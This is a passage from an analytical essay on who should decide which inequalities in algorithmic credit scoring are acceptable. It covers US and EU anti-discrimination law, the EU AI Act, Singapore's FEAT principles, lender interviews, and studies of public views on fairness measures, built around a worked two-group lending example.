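State laws fill some of the gap. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and in May 2026 Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law. Lenders that operate nationwide may therefore keep testing their models for disparities, whatever the bureau's position.

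New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact in December 2025 under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group for lenders, sued in September 2026, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. The bureau similarly worries that lenders will balance outcomes by race to avoid being sued.

How well that argument works depends on how a lender responds. Suppose a lender notices its 30-point gap and buys records that split group B's bottom band. It acted because of a racial disparity, but it still applies one cutoff to everyone and gives the same answer to applicants with the same chance of repaying. Suppose another lender quietly lowers its cutoff for group B. It treats equally risky people differently because of race, which is what the Association says it fears. A rule that pushed lenders only towards better records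 would be hard to describe as racial balancing, unless even looking at the disparity is wrong.

Fear of litigation could still lead a lender to close an approval gap when the law doesn't require it to. Suppose the lender believes its cutoff is justified but sees a 20% chance that a lawsuit will cost it $1 million. The expected cost is $200,000, while closing the gap with 300 loans costs $150,000. A lender that considered only these two figures would close the gap, even though disparate treatment law forbids it to use race to decide who gets the loans. The risk is greatest if courts let cases proceed on raw approval rates, and smaller if they require plaintiffs to identify a policy and a workable alternative early in the case. The Association's argument is therefore stronger against careless enforcement than against the effects test itself.

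### What European lenders must do

European law has its own version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts people of one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The necessity requirement is much like the American test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. A lender could probably justify an 80% cutoff based on good records, but probably not the use of neighbourhood averages if better records were easy to get.

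The 2023 consumer credit directive bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as nationality, sex or ethnic origin, but allows them to offer different conditions where objective criteria justify the difference. When lenders assess an applicant, they may not use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin, or information from social networks. If the assessment is automated, the applicant can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

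The directive also limits how far a lender can correct an inequality. A lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage. In the ordinary sense of the word, Group B's bottom band, with a 70% chance of repaying, would seem to qualify, but a band with a 40% chance would not, even if the lender wanted to close the gap and was willing to bear the loss.

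The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Companies that build them must check their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. Lenders must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

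These duties are mostly about finding and recording problems. A developer that discovered the 30-point gap would have to turn to the law on indirect discrimination to determine whether the gap was unlawful. It might also struggle to find the gap, since European lenders seldom know their applicants' ethnic origin. The AI Act allows developers, under strict conditions, to process such data when they need it to detect and correct bias, even though lenders are barred from using it to decide who gets a loan.

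## Who should decide which inequalities are unacceptable?

Legislatures and courts have ruled out some predictors of risk, but they have not settled how much profit a lender should give up for an extra repaid loan, or how wide the gap in approval rates between groups may be. If acceptable inequality depends on what a model is for, somebody has to settle these questions for each use. The candidates could include the lender, the developers who build its models, a regulator, the legislature together with the courts, and the people whom the decisions affect.

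Ideally, whoever decides would know how the decision affects people, gain nothing from it and be accountable to someone for it. Different lenders would also treat similar applicants similarly. None of the possible decision-makers does well by all four standards.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability | Consistency between lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Knows its costs, records and models | Profits from the answer | To owners, and to customers who can leave | Low |
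| Developers | Know how data and targets change results | Depend on the lender for their pay | To the lender's managers | Low |
| Regulator | Can compare many lenders | No direct profit, but political and industry pressure | To the legislature and courts | High within its territory |
| Legislature and courts | Broad, seldom technical | Legislators want votes | To voters and higher courts | High, but the rules are general |
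| People affected | Know what a loan or refusal does to them | Want loans or lower prices | Usually to nobody | Depends on who takes part |

### The lender's claim

The lender knows things that others have to ask it for, such as what a default costs and which records it could buy. It also bears the loss. If a regulator orders the lender in the two-group example to make 300 extra loans in group B's bottom band, the lender pays the $150,000, so the regulator has less reason to check whether the money is well spent.

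But the lender can pass the cost on by charging $100 more on each of its other 1,500 loans, and borrowers who default suffer harm that never appears in its accounts.

The lender also has a stake in the answer, because leaving the 30-point gap alone earns it $150,000 more than closing it with extra loans. A manager who thinks the gap is fair will make the same decision as one who merely finds it profitable, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart. Owners can dismiss either manager and customers can leave, but the 400 people the lender refuses in group B can do neither. If they apply elsewhere, a rival with similar costs will probably use a similar cutoff.

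Developers are the first to see how a choice of data changes who gets a loan, but they work for the lender, and the public has even less control over them.

### How lenders decide in practice

Some lenders score people who have no credit history from their transactions and the data on their phones. *Cracking the Credit Code*, from IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, explains that such models aim to reach people whom traditional measures leave out. Twenty-five people who run, build, fund or study such lenders in low- and middle-income countries gave interviews between August 2023 and February 2024 about what makes lending fair, with gender as the main example. Twelve were managers outside the data science teams, seven led or worked in data science, four were investors and two were partner researchers. Fifteen were based in the United States and only one in Kenya, where these apps are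 especially common.

Nearly all the lenders insisted that they were fair, but few could say what they meant by it. Most either had not considered fairness when they designed their models or thought it enough to leave gender out of the data. Others thought they were fair because they lent to people whom banks ignored. One chief executive equated fairness with accuracy. Women in his markets have less money on average, so he thought it correct that they get lower scores on average. He also thought lending was a bad way to fix social inequality, because loans harm people who can't repay them.

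None of the interviewees defined fairness as equal approval rates for men and women. Only one described a numerical test of fairness, which compares losses with revenue across groups of customers. Her company was also the only one with an ethics committee.

More than 160 people were invited, and those who accepted were probably more interested in fairness than those who didn't, which makes the lack of measurement more striking. But most of these companies were young firms in lightly regulated markets. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending*, Green, a data scientist who used to work on algorithmic fairness at the CFPB, says many US lenders investigate when a group's approval rate falls below 80% or 90% of the comparison group's. The contrast suggests that lenders measure gaps when a regulator might ask about them.

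The interviews also show how profit can influence which inequalities a lender accepts. Most interviewees said women repaid more reliably than men but took smaller loans. Suppose a lender charges 15% interest, spends $5 processing each loan and recovers nothing from defaulters. A $50 loan to a woman with a 98% chance of repaying earns the lender $1.35 on average, while a $200 loan to a man with a 94% chance earns $11.20. A lender that ranks applicants by profit will prefer the man, although he is the greater risk. This inequality doesn't reflect credit risk, but a lender that judges fairness by how accurately it predicts profit would find nothing wrong with it. Several employees said pressure from investors had made them change their approach or focus on customers who were easier to reach. A researcher at an organisation that invests in such lenders said the lenders have growth targets to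 meet and would need more resources to build fairness checks.

Singapore asks firms to consider which inequalities are unacceptable but leaves the decision to them. In 2018, its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published voluntary principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT. Under these principles, an automated system should not systematically disadvantage any individual or group unless the firm can justify it. Firms should also justify their use of personal attributes and use AI in line with their own ethical standards.

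Veritas, a consortium that the Authority set up in 2019, turned the principles into a method. A firm states its system's purpose and fairness aims, and whom the system might harm. It then checks its data and models for unintended bias, measures any disadvantage, justifies the personal attributes it uses and plans how to monitor the results. In November 2025 the Authority proposed guidelines for all financial institutions on managing AI risk.

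Veritas would clearly improve on having no definition of fairness. But, like Key Ethics Indicators, it lets two lenders arrive at opposite policies in good faith, so someone outside the firm has to be willing to challenge its stated aims.

### Who defines merit?

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that the leading measures of fairness take the decision-maker's goal as given. Kasy and Abebe use "merit" for whatever the decision-maker cares about, which for a lender is usually repayment. The measures test whether people of equal merit are treated equally. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly and maximizes profit will satisfy predictive parity, however unequal the results and whatever made some people less likely to repay.

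One of their examples applies well to the two-group lender. Suppose at first that the lender knows only which group an applicant belongs to and may legally use that information. The average chance of repaying is 89.5% in group A and 82.0% in group B, so both groups clear the cutoff and the lender approves all 2,000 people. The lender fails predictive parity because approved borrowers in group B repay less often.

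Now suppose it learns exactly who will repay. It approves only those 1,715 people, so everyone it approves in either group repays, and it passes. But 285 people have lost their loans, 180 of them in group B, and the approval gap has grown from zero to 7.5 percentage points.

Kasy and Abebe assume in this example that everyone gains equally from a favourable decision, which suits jobs better than loans. The 285 people would all have defaulted, and many of them may be better off without the debt. So the example shows that predictive parity does not account for how decisions affect people, but it does not show that better prediction harms borrowers.

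They also tested the idea on the COMPAS data about American defendants, estimating how risk scores affected time in jail. Lowering Black defendants' scores by one point and raising white defendants' by one would cut the racial gap in average jail time from about 23 days to 12, though it would move the scores further from predictive parity. Perfect predictions would satisfy predictive parity, but they would leave the racial gap at about 23 days and more than double the spread in jail time among all defendants. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that the recorded facts about defendants capture everything that affects both their scores and their time in jail.

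Kasy and Abebe want people to ask who gets to choose an algorithm's goal. They propose measuring that power by working out how much weight a decision-maker would have to give each person's welfare for its actual decisions to be the best ones. Suppose borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying gain $570 on average from a loan that costs the lender $500. A lender that refuses them is acting as if a dollar gained by them were worth less than 88 cents of its own money ($500 divided by $570). Its other decisions are consistent with giving borrowers no weight at all, because it approves only loans that make money. A regulator with good estimates of what borrowers gain could calculate this figure for every lender.

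In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the owners of capital, including in consumer credit. He would judge decisions by their effects on people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse off.

The objection doesn't apply to every fairness measure. Equal approval rates don't depend on a definition of merit, and a lender could include borrowers' welfare among its aims. Kasy and Abebe show that profit shouldn't define merit by default. That would be equally true if a regulator adopted predicted repayment as its only standard. Their alternative still leaves open who decides, because their guide to auditing an algorithm begins with choices about which outcomes matter, how to measure inequality, and whether to count only applicants or the whole population.

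### The case for democratic control

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues that picking a fairness measure means choosing between competing values, so it is a political decision that people should settle through democratic communication. Wong recommends accountability for reasonableness, a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for decisions about rationing health care. It has four conditions. The institution must publish its decisions and its reasons. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to challenge a decision and get it revised, and somebody must enforce the other three conditions.

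Under this framework, the two-group lender would have to publish its 80% cutoff and explain that loans below it lose money. Refused applicants could reply that rent records would identify many of them as good risks, and the lender would have to respond.

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, similarly argues that decision-makers owe people a justification for what their systems do. He draws on the ideal of public reason, which holds that those with power over others should justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept. A lender's explanation that its other customers would have to cover the losses seems to meet this standard, but an explanation that it finds group B unpleasant to deal with does not.

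These tests can rule out bad reasons, but good ones may still conflict, and somebody then has to choose between them even after everyone has made their case. For example, a fair-minded person could accept both that careful borrowers shouldn't pay for other people's defaults and that lenders shouldn't add to the harm done by unfair employers.

Legislatures have the best claim to make choices that bind everyone, because voters can remove their members. Only they can raise taxes to pay for a correction. But a statute can't sensibly set a cutoff for every product, and it may take years to amend. Courts can protect a group that always loses elections, but they hear only the disputes people bring, and most refused applicants never learn how the lender treated anyone else.

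A regulator can fill in the details and apply them to every lender. It can also collect results from all of them, so it may notice that one lender gives up far less than its rivals do for an extra loan. But its view can change with the government, as the CFPB's did in 2026, and American lenders now face different federal and state rules on the same gap. Consulting the public also does not give the public control. The bureau adopted its rule unchanged even though most comments opposed it.

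### What people think about loans

If these choices belong to the public, it helps to know what the public thinks. Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked online participants in the United States how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. The first experiment, with about 200 participants, varied the applicants' repayment rates. The second, with about 1,800, also gave the applicants' race. Overall, people preferred dividing the money in proportion to the repayment rates over splitting it equally or giving it all to the safer applicant. With rates of 90% and 10%, for example, a proportional split would give the applicants $45,000 and $5,000. People also tended to rate giving everything to the safer applicant as fairer when that applicant was Black.

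The result is hard to apply to a real lender. The officer in the experiment had a fixed sum to hand out, which makes a loan look like a gift. A lender that loses money on a $10,000 loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying will usually also lose money, though less, on a $4,000 loan to the same person.

The sociologist Barbara Kiviat asked a nationally representative sample of Americans which data lenders and car insurers could fairly use. People drew sharp distinctions between kinds of data, even when told that the data predicted defaults or claims. They wanted a logical connection between the data and the outcome, and they disliked categories that lump together people who are morally different. But a lender that followed their views might have to drop data whose connection with repayment is real but hard to see.

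More recent studies ask people to choose among formal measures. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, explained eight of them to 18 people without AI expertise, using a model that rated credit as good or bad. Nobody put equal approval rates first. Three other measures were the most popular:

- Seven people chose equal approval rates among applicants who match on relevant facts, such as savings and employment.
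- Six chose a test of whether the decision stays the same when only a protected characteristic changes.
- Five chose similar decisions for similar applicants.

(Two people put the second and third measures joint first.)

The participants then met in three teams to agree on a measure. The first team voted and split evenly between the top two measures. The second insisted on unanimity and got stuck, because nobody changed their mind after hearing the others. In the third, two people dominated the debate. All three teams eventually combined measures, but they disagreed about which to apply first. The compromises show that ordinary people can negotiate about technical measures, and that the outcome depends on the voting rule and on who talks most.

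A larger study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), let people choose both the fairness measures and the characteristics to apply them to. Again, nobody chose equal approval rates. Of the 26 participants whose choices the researchers analysed, 21 wanted to check for unfairness by gender and 21 by foreign worker status, but 15 also chose whether the applicant had a telephone, and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. Twenty used different measures for different characteristics, and ten changed their priorities during the session. The researchers left out four other people, who thought fairness meant deciding by ability to repay, because the measures on offer didn't fit that view. The results therefore understate support for simple risk-based lending.

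Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, went further and helped 18 people write their own fairness criteria. One person wanted to know how often the model gave a good rating to foreign workers who had paid late in the past but were actually good risks. Criteria like this one can reveal groups that a lender would not think to check.

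The three measures that participants in the *EARN Fairness* study liked most do not require equal approval rates across groups. In the two-group example, suppose the relevant facts are the ones that sort applicants into the three bands. A single 80% cutoff then satisfies all three measures, because it gives matching applicants the same approval rate, ignores group membership and treats similar people alike. It still leaves a 30-point approval gap between the groups. The participants seem to have objected mainly to lenders using irrelevant facts about people, rather than to unequal results.

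### What can majority opinion justify?

Samples of 18 or 26 people can't establish what the public thinks, and these participants were fairly young. The samples may also have missed the people with the most at stake. Of the 18 people who wrote their own criteria, 12 had been approved for a loan before and five had no experience of borrowing. Luo and colleagues also asked participants how much unfairness they would tolerate, but not how many more defaults or how much less profit they would accept in exchange for reducing it. Someone who demands a gap of no more than 5 points may change their mind after learning who would pay for it.

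Even a perfect survey would leave several problems. Suppose all 2,000 applicants in the two-group example vote purely in their own interest on whether to fund 300 extra loans in group B's bottom band with a $100 fee. The 1,500 people who already qualify would vote against, and the 400 who might get one of the loans would vote in favour. The 100 people in group A's bottom band would neither gain nor lose. The proposal would lose by 1,500 votes to 400, even if each new loan were worth many times what it cost. The same loans could win approval if taxpayers paid for them instead.

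Majority voting may also fail to settle the question. Suppose a third of voters rank the single cutoff first, the extra loans second and a lower cutoff for everyone third. Another third rank the extra loans first, the lower cutoff second and the single cutoff third. The rest rank the lower cutoff first, the single cutoff second and the extra loans third. Two-thirds of voters then prefer the single cutoff to the extra loans, two-thirds prefer the extra loans to the lower cutoff, and two-thirds prefer the lower cutoff to the single cutoff. If the options are put to the vote two at a time, with the loser dropped, whoever sets the order can decide the result.

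A majority vote also cannot make an unjust policy just, or change how many borrowers will repay. If most people were content for lenders to refuse an unpopular minority, that would be a reason to protect the minority.

Majority opinion has more authority when several policies are reasonable and people need one rule, as when deciding whether to give up $300 or $700 for an extra repaid loan. Experts cannot determine a correct figure, and one the public chose after seeing the costs is easier to justify to the losing side than one a lender chose for itself. A lender can also learn from public opinion which of its practices need explaining. If most people think owning a telephone has nothing to do with repaying a loan, the lender should at least have to show that it does.

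### Public limits and private choices

One reply to the case for full democratic control is that public bodies can set limits and let firms choose within them. Green holds a version of this view. He says choosing a fairness measure is a question of values for everyone, not only for data scientists and lawyers, but he wants regulators to give lenders some flexibility in how they test their models. He also thinks the right measure depends on how a model is used. In his view, approval rates matter most in decisions about who gets credit, while equal accuracy for everyone matters most in estimating house prices.

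In Green's illustration, a lender compares groups' approval rates and acts according to the size of the gap. If one group's rate is below 80% of another's, the lender searches for a model that narrows the gap. Between 80% and 90%, it still searches, but limits how much the new model may worsen errors for other groups. Above 90%, it may do nothing. The two-group lender starts at 67%, so it would have to search. If it found the records that split group B's bottom band, it would reach 89% and could proceed more cautiously. Green understood the federal credit statute to cover disparate impact. The CFPB now denies that it does, but a lender or a state could still adopt the scheme.

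A regulator could also limit the cost that lenders must bear. Suppose it required them to use any lawful method that adds approvals in a disadvantaged group for $100 or less each. A lender would have to buy better records that cost it $50 for each extra approval, but it would not have to make the 300 extra loans, which would cost $500 each. Lenders would still make the decisions they are best placed to make, such as which records to buy, and applicants would get the same minimum from every lender.

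Competition would probably push most lenders towards that minimum, since a lender that gave up $500 would have higher costs than its rivals. The public limit would then largely determine how much lenders correct, leaving them mainly to choose how, so the process for setting the limit is important. A regulator could show refused applicants, defaulters and the borrowers who would pay the fee what the others would lose under a proposed figure, and then ask each group to comment on it.
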